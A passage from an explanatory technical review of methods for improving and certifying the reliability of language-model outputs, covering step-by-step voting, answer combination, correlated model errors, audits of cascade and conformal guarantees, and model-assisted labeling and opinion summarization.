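The wrapper can try to make the votes less correlated. Meyerson and colleagues discard replies that are too long or badly formatted, because these often indicate that the model's reasoning has gone wrong, and they suggest rewording the prompt for each call. Suppose the model gets a step right 40 percent of the time with one wording, but 70 percent of the time on average over many wordings. If every vote uses a fresh random wording, the votes are independent with p = 70 percent, and voting until one answer leads by four gives the right answer about 97 percent of the time. Rewording won't help if the model misinterprets the task under nearly every wording.

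Even an unreliable checker can be much more efficient than voting. In Aksu's example, a model is right 55 percent of the time, and a checker accepts 80 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so an answer that passes five such checks is right 99.9 percent of the time. Finding one takes a few dozen calls, including those spent on rejected answers, while the lead-by-k rule would need about 350. But the five checks must make independent errors, and they may not if the same model is asked the same question five times.

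### Combining earlier answers

Voting chooses among answers the model has already given. Another approach is to put several of them in a new prompt and have the model write a better one. This could work even when the right answer is rare, provided the model can recognize or build on it. In *Algorithmic Thinking Theory*, Bateni and colleagues calculate how far this can raise accuracy. In their simplest mathematical model, a call's success rate rises from p to q if the prompt contains at most m earlier answers and at least one of them is right.

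Their branching algorithm generates separate answers, combines them in groups of m, combines the results in groups of m, and so on, without using any answer twice. If answers at one level are right with probability x, a group of m contains no right answer with probability (1 − x)ᵐ, so the next level is right with probability

q − (q − p)(1 − x)ᵐ.

With p = 10 percent, q = 80 percent and m = 3, the success rate rises from 10 percent to 29, 55, 74 and 79 percent over four rounds, using a total of 121 calls. It then levels off at 79.4 percent, where the formula's output equals its input x. Bateni and colleagues prove that no other way of choosing which earlier answers to include can exceed this limit, because reusing answers can only make them positively correlated, which makes it more likely that all m are wrong together.

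Another method gives each new call the m most recent answers. It takes fewer calls, only one per new answer, but in this example its success rate levels off at 75.8 percent because neighboring answers depend on many of the same earlier answers.

Longer prompts may also make a right answer harder to use. In a second version of the model, one right answer among m gives a success rate of qᵐ⁻¹, and a prompt with only wrong answers always fails. The highest achievable success rate is 2 − 1/q, or p if that is larger. This is about 89 percent for q = 90 percent, and combining answers doesn't help if q is 50 percent or less. If the algorithm always uses the most recent answers, they will eventually all be wrong, and every answer after that will be wrong too.

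These results depend on the strong assumption that the model's chance of success depends only on how many earlier answers the prompt contains and whether any of them is right. Under this assumption, a persuasive wrong answer does no more harm than an obviously wrong one, and three right answers help no more than one. It also makes no difference whether the wrong answers all agree, although a real model might well follow the majority.

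In a small supporting experiment, Bateni and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro two competition math questions that it usually got wrong, along with earlier answers to them, and made 30 calls for each combination of answers. Accuracy fell as they added wrong answers beside a single right one, as the second version of the theoretical model predicts. By their estimate, including five sampled answers would raise accuracy by about 40 percentage points over a call without any. They describe Gemini as a particularly strong verifier on these two questions. The theory needs that ability, but the experiment can't establish it for other questions.

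The theory also treats every answer as either entirely right or wrong. Bateni and colleagues call this a significant drawback for harder problems, where every attempt may fail but two incomplete answers might be combined into a correct one. They suggest scoring partial answers and measuring how well they complement each other, but their theorems don't yet cover this.

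## Experiments on whether model errors are independent

The proofs about voting assume that the right answer is the most common one at every step and that the votes are independent. In two experiments, nearly the same voting algorithm succeeded on one puzzle and failed on another.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues ran MAKER on the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model gave a wrong answer in roughly one in 1,000 replies shorter than about 700 tokens. At that rate, requiring a lead of k = 3 votes should select a wrong answer about once in a billion steps. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. If voting let through an average of three or more errors per run, the chance of a perfect run would have been at most about 5 percent, so the error rate after voting was very probably below three in a million.

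Before the full run, they tested for repeated errors by running the model twice on the same 10,000 random steps, and no step was wrong both times. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each run would have contained only about ten errors. If a step that failed once had a 20 percent chance of failing again, the test would have found no repeats about one time in nine.

Some errors did repeat on the same step in the full run. If errors had been independent and occurred at a rate of one in 1,000, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only about one step in the whole puzzle. This happened on many more steps when the wrapper kept very long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. In one long reply, the model misjudged which disks were free to move and then went over the same options until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. MAKER discarded replies of more than 750 tokens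 and any with formatting errors. Long replies were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but discarding both kinds of reply removed many of the repeated errors.

Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. The right move was to take disk 2 from the top of one peg. The wrong replies moved disk 13 onto that peg, as if the peg's bottom disk were on top. They also differed on where disk 13 belonged in the new position, so MAKER counted them as two different answers. If they had all given the same position, the wrong move would have been harder to beat. Meyerson and colleagues continued sampling after the vote ended, and the right answer's lead kept growing, so it seems to have been the model's most common answer.

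Ordinary code could have settled this step without a vote, because the rules forbid placing disk 13 on disk 2, but MAKER's wrapper checked only the format of each reply and whether all 20 disks appeared exactly once.

### A shorter puzzle where voting failed

Pushkin and Abbé tried step-by-step voting on Checkers Jumping. In this puzzle, n red and n blue checkers start at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them, and the player swaps the two colors by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is only 195 for n = 13. As in MAKER, each prompt contained a winning strategy and the current position, and voting continued until one answer led by three votes. The table shows the percentage of 50 runs that solved the whole puzzle.

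| Model | n | Moves | One call per step | Voting | Voting with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the 288-move puzzle almost every time but never solved the 255-move puzzle, so the number of moves doesn't explain these results. Voting failed on the shorter puzzle because the model was wrong more than half the time on a few steps, where adding votes couldn't help. In Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8 percent on every step.

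Most of the errors that Pushkin and Abbé inspected were copying errors. The model chose a correct move but wrote the new row with one checker too many or too few in a long block of the same color. Disks in Towers of Hanoi have different numbers, which makes them easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but haven't tested this.

This also means the experiment wasn't a full test of MAKER. Its voting method didn't include a check like MAKER's that every disk is present. Counting the checkers in each reply would have caught rows of the wrong length, so a wrapper that did this might have solved many more of the puzzles.

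The paper's own remedy, LEAD, is to look ahead. The wrapper first requests several separate answers for the next step, usually n, and accepts the answer if all agree. Otherwise, it has the model write out eight steps at a time, starting from both the current position and the previous one. It discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made and counts the remaining sequences' answers for the disputed step as votes. This helps because the model can be more likely to get a step right partway through a sequence than at its start. On GPT-5.2's hardest step at n = 15, eight-step sequences were right 50 percent of the time when they began at that step, 74 percent when they began one step earlier, and every time when they began two or three steps earlier.

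At n = 13, look-ahead raised o4-mini's token use per attempt from 1.5 million with plain voting to about 7 million. It also doesn't help if the first answers are unanimous and wrong. At n = 17, this happened so often with GPT-5.2 that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first answers from 17 to 70.

### Repeated calls to one model

Two calls with the same prompt can be statistically independent and still make the same mistake. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) used questions with numerical answers to separate these two properties in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They asked 15 openly available models 529 Fermi questions, which call for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, and collected 2.5 million answers. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1.

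They write the error of each answer as

e = μ + c + u,

where μ is the model's average error over all questions, c is the further error that all its answers to this question share, and u is the part that varies from call to call. If c has variance A and u has variance B, the mean of N independent answers has an expected squared error of

μ² + A + B/N.

More calls reduce only the last term. Within a question, the errors u were almost uncorrelated, as independent sampling implies. But A made up about 91 percent of the variance for the typical model. Averaging 30 answers therefore reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7 percent. The error would have fallen by 74 to 79 percent if the answers to each question had been centered on the true value.

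Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 made four models' answers spread about four times as widely, but changed the error of a ten-answer average by at most about 1 percent. When copies of a model read and revised each other's answers for two rounds, the spread within a team fell by 93 percent, while the shared error was almost unchanged.

Li and Hai found a similar pattern for yes-or-no judgments. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims were supported, math solutions were right, programs worked and answers were true. Taking the majority of three calls to the same model barely helped, because the model usually gave the same answer each time.

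Repeated calls differ only in the random choice of words, so voting removes only the errors that come from that randomness. MAKER worked because nearly all of GPT-4.1-mini's errors on its puzzle were occasional errors of this kind. The Fermi study covers only models with up to 72 billion parameters and without extended reasoning, so the proportions could differ for the strongest current models.

### Calls to different models

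Different models are trained differently, and their errors are less alike than those of repeated answers from one model. In the Fermi study, the correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.91 within a model and 0.59 between models. Li and Hai estimated the correlation between underlying scores, which averaged 0.84 for repeated calls to one model and about 0.6 for openly available models from different families. By their formula, unlimited voting with a correlation of 0.6 would reduce a 20 percent error rate to about 14 percent.

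These gains are often smaller than the differences in accuracy between models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared votes among three answers from the best of a group of similarly accurate models with votes among single answers from three models in the group. The mixed votes were more accurate by about 2.7 percentage points on average. But across all possible trios from 15 models of varying quality, the majority vote on a hard test was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member. In the Fermi study, mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 percent compared with averaging repeated answers from each model separately. None of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than repeated answers from the most accurate model.

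*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models averaged about 75 percent, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 percent. The most common answer was right 84.3 percent of the time, whereas a majority vote would have been right about 98 percent of the time if the models' errors had been independent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

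Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, which is true for a user who already knows which model is best. Finding the best model requires a sample of questions with reference answers. Without one, voting is a reasonable choice, since it beat 11 of the 15 models.

A user with a sample of checked answers can do better than a simple majority vote. Li and Hai used half of their questions to measure each model's accuracy and correlations, and the other half to test how many "yes" votes a committee should require. The best number depends on whether wrongly accepting something is worse than wrongly rejecting it. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Adjusting the threshold for how bad each kind of error is, while assuming independent errors, lowered the loss to 52.50. Taking the correlations into account lowered it further, to 50.77. Most of the gain therefore came from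 weighing the two kinds of error, although including the correlations made predictions of committee performance much more accurate. Both halves came from the same benchmarks, so the study doesn't show whether the measured correlations would apply to a different task.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

If every model gives a wrong answer, no method of choosing among their answers can produce a right one. Let β be the share of questions on which this happens. Voting, cascades and routers (programs that choose which model should answer each question) can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions. This limit doesn't apply to methods that generate a new answer, such as putting earlier answers into another prompt.

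Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On competition math questions with free-form answers, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 (5.2 percent), so picking a correct answer whenever any model gave one would have scored 94.8 percent. The best single model scored 83.6 percent. On 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models tested failed on five (7.9 percent). These counts are small, and the 95 percent interval for the programming figure runs from 2.6 to 17.6 percent.

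Correlations between pairs of models can't determine β. Suppose three models answer four questions. In one case, all three fail on question 1, and each fails alone on one of the other questions. In another case, all three are right on question 1, and a different pair fails on each of the others. In both cases, every model is wrong on two questions, and every pair is wrong together on exactly one. But β is 25 percent in the first case and zero in the second. For the math questions, a bell-curve model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted a β of 2.3 percent, less than half the actual value. Error floors calculated from pairwise correlations, including Li and Hai's, may therefore be too low for large groups of models.

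Even when the ceiling on a router's accuracy is high, actual routers may not reach it. On an easier mix of questions, Chen tried four routers, and none was clearly better than always using the best model. One of them, GPT-5-mini with a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the same model.

The format of the answers has a large effect on β. Chen tested models on graduate-level science questions from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark. When the questions came with four options, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without the options, all the models failed on the same 10 of 79 questions (12.7 percent), and average accuracy fell from 66 to 51 percent. The subject matter was the same, but a panel of five models graded the free-form answers, which adds some uncertainty.

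Lucky guesses probably explain much of this difference. If 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 percent of the time. In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues describe as the group "knowing" the answer. Random guessing would have done as well, so this measure is weak evidence of what the models know. It is even less informative for yes-or-no questions like the clinician's. A program that always answers "yes" and another that always answers "no" together have a β of zero, but they can't help find randomized trials.

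Some shared failures also come from flaws in the test. All 15 models missed the same five Colombian questions. One depended on a document that the prompt didn't include, another was ambiguous, and a third concerned a disputed legal doctrine. Flaws like these make models look more alike than they are, so a study of shared errors needs someone to read the questions that every model misses. In a similar check, Fortuna and Bertalanič found possible mistakes in 5.5 percent of their reference answers, too few to explain most of the shared error.

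### Two models that agree on a false claim

People often use one model to check another and treat agreement as a sign that a claim is true. The danger is that both accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often this happens. If the models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then both accept a false claim with probability

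p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each of two models accepts 20 percent of false claims, and the correlation ρ between their errors on those claims is 0.36. Both then accept a false claim 9.8 percent of the time. Replacing one with a less similar model, so that ρ falls to 0.26, lowers that rate to 8.2 percent. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and instead reducing both models' error rates to 15 percent lowers the rate to 6.8 percent.

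Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 openly available models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind, shared acceptance rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Choosing a checker from another company therefore gives only weak protection, and the checker's accuracy usually matters more.

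They also detect some shared errors without reference answers by having the wrapper ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, both are wrong about the false one. Counting these cases proves a minimum rate of shared errors without any assumption about the models. But it can't show that the rate is low, because it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

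## Audits of statistical guarantees

A guaranteed error rate can fail to hold because the proof or the code is wrong, or because a user breaks one of the proof's assumptions. A guarantee that holds can still be too weak to be useful. Researchers have tested several methods that rely on a sample of checked answers and found all of these problems among them.

### Cascades that miss their targets

In *ACTIS*, Marchant, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues (2026) tested whether LOTUS and similar systems miss their precision and recall targets more often than the probability δ that the user allows. Each of their 42 benchmarks combined a collection of records, a yes-or-no question and a small model. The collections ranged from 1,000 to 973,085 records, of which between 0.1 and 87 percent matched. A large model had already labeled every record, so they could calculate each cascade's exact precision and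 recall against those labels.

They ran each method 1,000 times per benchmark, with a fresh random sample each time, and counted the runs that missed the target. If δ is 5 percent, a sound method should miss in about 50 runs or fewer. To allow for chance, they certified a failure only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate lay above 5 percent, which takes at least 65 misses. They certified a method as sound if the whole interval lay below 5 percent, which takes 36 or fewer. Counts from 37 to 64 were inconclusive. A method whose true miss rate was exactly 5 percent would be certified a failure by chance on about one benchmark in 42.

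With a target of 95 percent and δ at 5 percent, LOTUS failed on 38 of the 42 benchmarks. On those 38, it missed the target in 86 percent of runs on average. The lower of its precision and recall had a median of 60 percent and fell to 19 percent in the worst case. With the target lowered to 70 percent, LOTUS still failed on 30 benchmarks.

ScaleDoc, another cascade system, is meant to guarantee a minimum F1 score, which combines precision and recall. It fell short of a 95 percent target on 27 benchmarks (64.3 percent). Its median score was 94.5 percent, and its worst was 9 percent.

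Two methods, ACTIS and an unpublished two-threshold version of BARGAIN, had no certified failures at any target or value of δ. Marchant and colleagues, who designed ACTIS, had an interest in the comparison, and they ran a faster rewrite of LOTUS's threshold code, but neither is likely to explain misses this large.

### Errors in the proofs and the code

Marchant and colleagues found several flaws in LOTUS but did not measure how much each one contributes. The LOTUS paper describes its statistical corrections but doesn't prove that both targets hold at the same time. To find the recall threshold, LOTUS picks a first threshold from the sample, uses it to adjust the target, and searches the same sample again without fully correcting for the search.

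The bell-curve approximation can also understate the margin of error. Suppose only 90 percent of the abstracts above a threshold match, and the sample includes 20 of them. There is about a 12 percent chance that all 20 match. The estimated variance is then zero, so the formula gives a precision of exactly 100 percent with no margin of error. This is most common when matches are rare.

The released code also mistakenly omits a step in the paper's method: when it estimates precision, it leaves out the weights that correct for the extra sampling of high-scoring records. Suppose half of the accepted abstracts have very high scores and 99 percent of those match, while only 80 percent of the other half match. The true precision is 89.5 percent. If the sample contains four abstracts from the high-scoring half for each one from the other half, the unweighted estimate is 95.2 percent, so the threshold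 passes a 95 percent target.

ScaleDoc's proof does not account for the search over thresholds, and it analyzes simple averages while the program uses smoothed ones. More seriously, neither the algorithm nor the code uses δ, the allowed probability of failure, so a user who asks for 1 percent gets the same thresholds as one who accepts 10 percent.

Marchant and colleagues also criticize the analysis behind Snowflake's streaming cascade for repeatedly applying bounds meant for a single look at the data. They did not test the system.

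### How ACTIS repairs the guarantee

ACTIS collects labels from the large model in batches and decides after each batch whether to continue, so it needs tests that stay valid whenever it stops. In the simplest version, the wrapper starts with an imaginary $1 for each threshold and bets that the threshold is safe. Each new label multiplies the money by

1 + λ(Z − m).

Here Z is the label's contribution to the measured precision or recall, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. m is what Z would average if the cascade exactly met its target, and λ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier labels. If the threshold is unsafe, Z averages less than m, so the bets lose money on average. In a losing game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $40 is at most one in 40. The wrapper can therefore check the total after every label and accept the threshold when it reaches $40, with at most a 2.5 percent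 chance of error.

With 50 candidates for the low threshold and 500 for the high one, there are 25,000 pairs. A Bonferroni correction over all of them would leave each test an error probability of only 0.0002 percent. ACTIS avoids this by using fixed sequence testing on the low thresholds first and then on the high ones. It can test them separately because recall depends only on the low threshold, since the cascade loses matches only below it. Each test of a low threshold gets the full 2.5 percent. Each test of a high threshold gets 0.05 percent, because the wrapper has already used the data to choose one of 50 low thresholds.

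The betting version has a proof that holds at any sample size. The default version of ACTIS doesn't, because it replaces the bets with a bell-curve approximation that works better when some records are more likely to be sampled than others. To guard against lucky runs, the default version never accepts a threshold based on a single label, and it requires the labels to show a minimum amount of variation and the number of errors to pass an exact test. Without these checks, it failed on three benchmarks at the 95 percent target, with a miss rate of up to 23 percent. With them, it did not fail on any of the 42 benchmarks, but this doesn't prove that it will always meet its target.

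### What a sound cascade saves

The table shows the percentage of records that each method sent to the large model, with both targets at 95 percent and δ at 5 percent. The "minimum" column gives the lowest percentage that meets the targets, which a user could find only by knowing every label.

| Collection | Small model | Minimum | ACTIS | BARGAIN | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed, 79% match | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 15 | 25 | 9 |
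| Reviews, 6% match | GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 33 | 65 | 7 |
| ImageNet photos, 0.1% match | ResNet-50 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| Wiki, 34% match | Llama-3.2-1B | 92 | 97 | 98 | 56 |
| PubMed, 0.6% match | GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 100 | 100 | 56 |

LOTUS appears to need the fewest calls, but it met its guarantee only on ImageNet. In three of the other rows, it made fewer calls than any thresholds that meet the targets would need.

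ACTIS saves a lot of work on the first three collections but almost none on the last two, because the small model's scores there barely separate matches from other records. The guarantee still holds on those two, but only because the large model processes nearly every record. A clinician can't know in advance whether ACTIS will save work, and it could easily save almost none on a rare type of trial that the small model recognizes poorly.

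### Changing the model's settings after calibration

A guarantee with a correct proof can also fail in use. Conformal prediction's guarantee, for example, requires calibration cases and new cases to be exchangeable. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the model and the type of question the same and changed only the temperature and the numerical precision, which is the number of bits used to store each of the model's weights. Companies often reduce precision to save memory.

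The audit covered eight small models at four temperatures and three levels of precision, for 12 combinations of settings. The target was a list of answers that includes the right one 90 percent of the time. The table gives results at a temperature of 0.5 and four-bit precision, averaged over the models. The last two columns cover calibration under the other 11 combinations.

| Task | Same settings (%) | Other settings, mean (%) | Other settings, worst (%) |
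|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard multiple choice) | 90.2 | 63.9 | 50.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 91.2 | 82.7 | 78.9 |
| DBPedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90.1 | 86.3 | 82.7 |

A fourth task, choosing actions on a phone, stayed within a few points of the target on average.

Temperature changes the probabilities that the threshold applies to. Suppose a model gives three study designs probabilities of 47, 33 and 19 percent at a temperature of 2, and 78, 20 and 2 percent at 0.5. A clinician who calibrates at 2 and gets a cutoff of 15 percent would list all three designs. At 0.5, the same cutoff drops the third, even though the model still ranks the designs in the same order. If the third design is often the right one, the lists will often miss it.

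On DBPedia-14, by contrast, mismatched settings raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B included the right topic, from 91 percent to an average of 95 percent. No simple rule predicted which changes would do harm.

Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that changing either temperature or precision alone can break the guarantee. Their averages don't establish that changing precision alone can do so, because nine of the 11 mismatched combinations also had a different temperature. Averaging over all three levels of precision in use hardly changed the MMLU-Pro results, which suggests that the guarantee broke mainly because of changes in temperature.

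They test two safeguards for users who don't know which settings will apply. The simpler one calibrates separately for each of the 12 combinations of settings and uses the most cautious threshold. That threshold is enough for every combination, because a more cautious threshold can only add answers to the list. The other uses the model's probabilities to guess which combinations are plausible and takes the most cautious threshold among those. It divides the allowed error between the guess and the list, so in practice its lists are longer.

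Both safeguards restored coverage in nearly every case. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options, the average list grew from 7.1 options with matching settings to 7.5 with the simpler safeguard and 8.6 with the other. The increase was larger for Gemma-2-2B on DBPedia-14, where the average list grew from 3.5 of the 14 topics to 6.0 and 10.8.

Even with matching settings, a list of seven options out of ten gives the user very little information. With mismatched settings, the lists on MMLU-Pro averaged four options, but they looked more informative because they left out right answers.

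Users who run their own model can avoid the problem by recording the settings and recalibrating after any change. But if they pay for access to a company's model, they may not learn that its precision has changed. In that case, the safeguards help only if users can calibrate under every combination of settings the company might use.

### Calibrating on another model's claims

Conformal factuality, which deletes doubtful claims from a text, has a similar weakness. To study its robustness, Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write biographies, solve math problems and answer search questions, with reference material in each prompt. They set the deletion threshold once using claims from the model's own answers and once using the claims that Mohri and Hashimoto had collected from GPT-4.

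Calibrating on GPT-4's claims could leave the share of error-free answers below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was largest in math. Some scoring methods still met the target, but they deleted many more true claims and were unreliable with other models. Part of the drop may come from different standards of truth, because people had judged GPT-4's claims, while GPT-5 nano judged the new ones. A user who borrows someone else's calibration data would often face both a different model and a different standard of truth.

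The researchers also replaced 10, 25 or 50 percent of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The share of error-free answers fell sharply as the proportion rose. Adding false claims to the calibration answers as well brought the share back up to the target, provided the proportion there was at least as high as in the test answers. But the resulting threshold was stricter and left many more answers with no claims at all.

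Empty answers count as error-free, so the answers users read can be less reliable than the guarantee suggests. Suppose the target is 95 percent and filtering empties half of the answers. Up to 5 in 100 answers may contain an error, and all of those are among the 50 with text, so the error rate among non-empty answers could be 10 percent. Chen and colleagues therefore report how many answers are non-empty and what share of those are error-free. They also check whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question. At high targets, every scoring method they tested kept only a limited share of the true claims.

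Using a larger model to score the claims did not reliably help. A small model trained to judge whether one text supports another did about as well as much larger language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. Filtering with the small model still doesn't solve the problem of lost text.

### Wrong conclusions from model labels

Social scientists often have a model label texts and then test a hypothesis on the labels, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labeling tasks from published studies with 18 models, used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, and compared each conclusion with the one from human labels.

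Without correction, the conclusions were wrong for about 31 percent of hypotheses with the best models and for half with the smallest ones. Missing a real effect was more common than finding a false one. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5 percent for detecting humor to more than 65 percent for classifying ideology. It approached 70 percent for results near the usual cutoff for statistical significance, a p-value of 0.05. Some of those disagreements mean little, because the comparison counts a human result with a p-value of 0.049 as an effect and one with a p-value of 0.051 as no effect.

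A dishonest researcher could choose among the models and a handful of rewordings of the prompt to produce a false effect for 94 percent of the hypotheses where no real effect existed, and to reverse the direction of 68 percent of the real effects. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt in advance.

They also tested 21 ways of using human labels, including Egami and colleagues' design-based supervised learning. Simply mixing human and model labels gave false effects 30 to 40 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for 100 human labels alone. The bias-corrected estimators reduced false effects to the guaranteed rate, but they missed real effects up to 60 percentage points more often.

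For example, suppose trials really are 10 percentage points more common among the clinician's 5,000 new abstracts than among the 5,000 old ones. The margin of error for uncorrected labels is so small that almost any difference will look significant, whether it is real or comes from the model's errors. The precision of the corrected estimate depends mainly on how many abstracts the clinician has read. If the model makes the same errors as in the earlier example of prediction-powered inference, the clinician would detect the 10-point difference only about a third of the time with 100 human labels, but almost always with 1,000. Even with 1,000 labels, the clinician would miss a 3-point difference about three times in four.

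Baumann and colleagues advise using only human labels for claims of a new discovery. This seems too strict, since their own results show that the corrected estimators also control false effects, and with a suitable weight on the model's labels, these estimators need not be less precise in large samples. But a corrected estimate using 100 human labels can match the precision of one using thousands only if the model is rarely wrong.

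## Trials with participants and use in practice

The audits of cascades could compare every output with a known label. The proofs about fair representation and honest reporting concern people's opinions and choices, so testing them requires participants, or at least text that people wrote for their own reasons.

### Testing the two queries

Fish and colleagues tested their queries with a survey on abortion policy, in which 100 US residents answered open questions and rated five example statements on the 0-to-6 scale described earlier. To predict one of these ratings, the wrapper gives GPT-4o the person's written answers, their ratings of the other four statements, and their reasons for those ratings. The model replies with a single digit. The wrapper averages the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, which avoids most ties when it ranks people.

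GPT-4o ordered 86.7 percent of pairs of ratings correctly, but a model could do fairly well at this just by predicting which statements are popular. Accuracy was 83.3 percent when both ratings in a pair concerned the same statement, where popularity cannot help. This figure is more relevant because the greedy process assigns a statement by ranking people's ratings of it. However, GPT-4o wrote the five example statements to be broadly appealing, while the process relies on predictions about statements tailored to particular groups, which the original participants never rated.

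No one has directly tested the generative query with people. In a 2023 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues drew 40 participants at random and looked for a statement whose 20th-highest rating was as high as possible, which is the task in the fourth of five rounds. They compared four prompts, which contained the answers of all 40 people, five random people, one random person, or one person and the five with the most similar views. Over 50 repetitions, the last prompt gave the most reliable results, but it produced the best of the four statements only about a third of the time. The wrapper therefore generates several candidates and keeps the one with the best predicted ratings.

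GPT-4 supplied all the ratings in this comparison, at a cost of about $500 for 8,000 predictions. The experiment shows which prompts work better by its ratings, but not how close any prompt comes to the best possible statement, which is what the theorem requires.

### Two pilots with different questions

The 2023 version of the paper reports a pilot on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, in which 93 of 100 people said their assigned statement captured their view "mostly" (18) or "perfectly" (75). The current version reports an August 2024 pilot on abortion policy, in which 84 of 100 people rated their assigned statement 5 ("excellently") or 6.

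The lower figure doesn't mean the process got worse. The first pilot used a five-level scale, and Fish and colleagues later adopted one with three levels above "well" to encourage finer distinctions. Abortion is also a more divisive topic.

In both pilots, the process generated five statements from the answers of one group of 100 US residents, and a second group of 100 rated them. The researchers then used these ratings to match 20 people to each statement. Matching people after seeing their ratings makes satisfaction look higher than a random assignment would. This is still a fair test of balanced justified representation, because the axiom requires only that some balanced assignment meets its condition.

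The theorem, however, covers only the people whose answers went into the process. Testing the statements on a fresh group shows whether they also suit people who didn't take part, which is more useful for a city to know. A good result depends on the queries, the greedy process and the similarity of the two groups, so it can't confirm the assumptions about any one of them.

Fish and colleagues also compared the abortion statements with five that came from a single prompt. With those, 78 of 100 raters gave one of the top two ratings, six fewer than with the statements from the process. That difference could be chance, but it matters for the axiom, because an ignored group needs at least 20 people. The process left only 16 people below 5. The single prompt left 22, who would count as an ignored group only if at least 20 of them would rate some other statement 5 or higher.

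High satisfaction doesn't prove that the axiom holds at the top level, because a group of 20 might all give a 6 to a statement that nobody has written. Fish and colleagues could check only the statements that participants had rated. Among these, the largest group with a valid objection had five members. Even when objectors didn't have to share a rating threshold, at most six people preferred any one of the single prompt's statements to their own. In the reverse comparison, the maximum was 12.

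If a check like this found a violation, the organizers could run the process again or use the statements people had already rated to choose a slate that satisfies the axiom. The second option works however badly the model performs, but its guarantee covers only those statements.

For the chatbot pilot, Fish and colleagues also read the original answers to check that the model hadn't invented the themes. Four of the five statements were about privacy or user control, and 72 of the 100 participants had raised at least one of these topics, though the survey's introduction hadn't mentioned either. The fifth was about truthfulness, which 48 had mentioned.

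Seven people in the fresh group felt less well represented. Four of them didn't trust companies to respect users' privacy choices or keep their data safe, and three thought the benefits of using all available data outweighed the privacy risks. The slate left out both of these coherent views, but neither group came close to the 20 people needed to deserve a statement. Neither pilot tested what happens when participants try to manipulate the model, and Fish and colleagues say the process still needs protection against hidden instructions.

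### PROSE on drug reviews and city comments

Boehmer and colleagues built a system called PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine) for their version with inexact queries and a word limit. It needs only some text from each person, not a special survey. They tested it on four collections:

- 80 reviews of a birth control pill, with eight for each rating from 1 to 10
- 80 reviews of the same pill, with only very low, middle and very high ratings
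- 80 reviews of an obesity drug, again with equal numbers for each rating
- comments by 41 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, on how to improve the city, from a public consultation on Polis

The word limit was 160 for the drug reviews, or two words per person, and 164 for Bowling Green, or four per person.

PROSE was compared with four simpler methods. One used the same process to choose five statements of any length. Another grouped similar texts and wrote one statement per group. The last two each used a single prompt, one containing everyone's text and the other only the topic.

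GPT-4o rated each statement from 1 to 6 using the second prompt mentioned earlier, reasoning step by step about what the statement left out or contradicted. The table gives the average rating and, in brackets, the percentage of 100 sampled alternative statements that revealed an ignored group.

| Method | Pill, even ratings | Pill, uneven ratings | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
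| PROSE | 3.42 (19) | 3.87 (14) | 3.39 (10) | 3.54 (5) |
| Five statements of any length | 3.05 (31) | 3.11 (34) | 3.20 (20) | 2.76 (22) |
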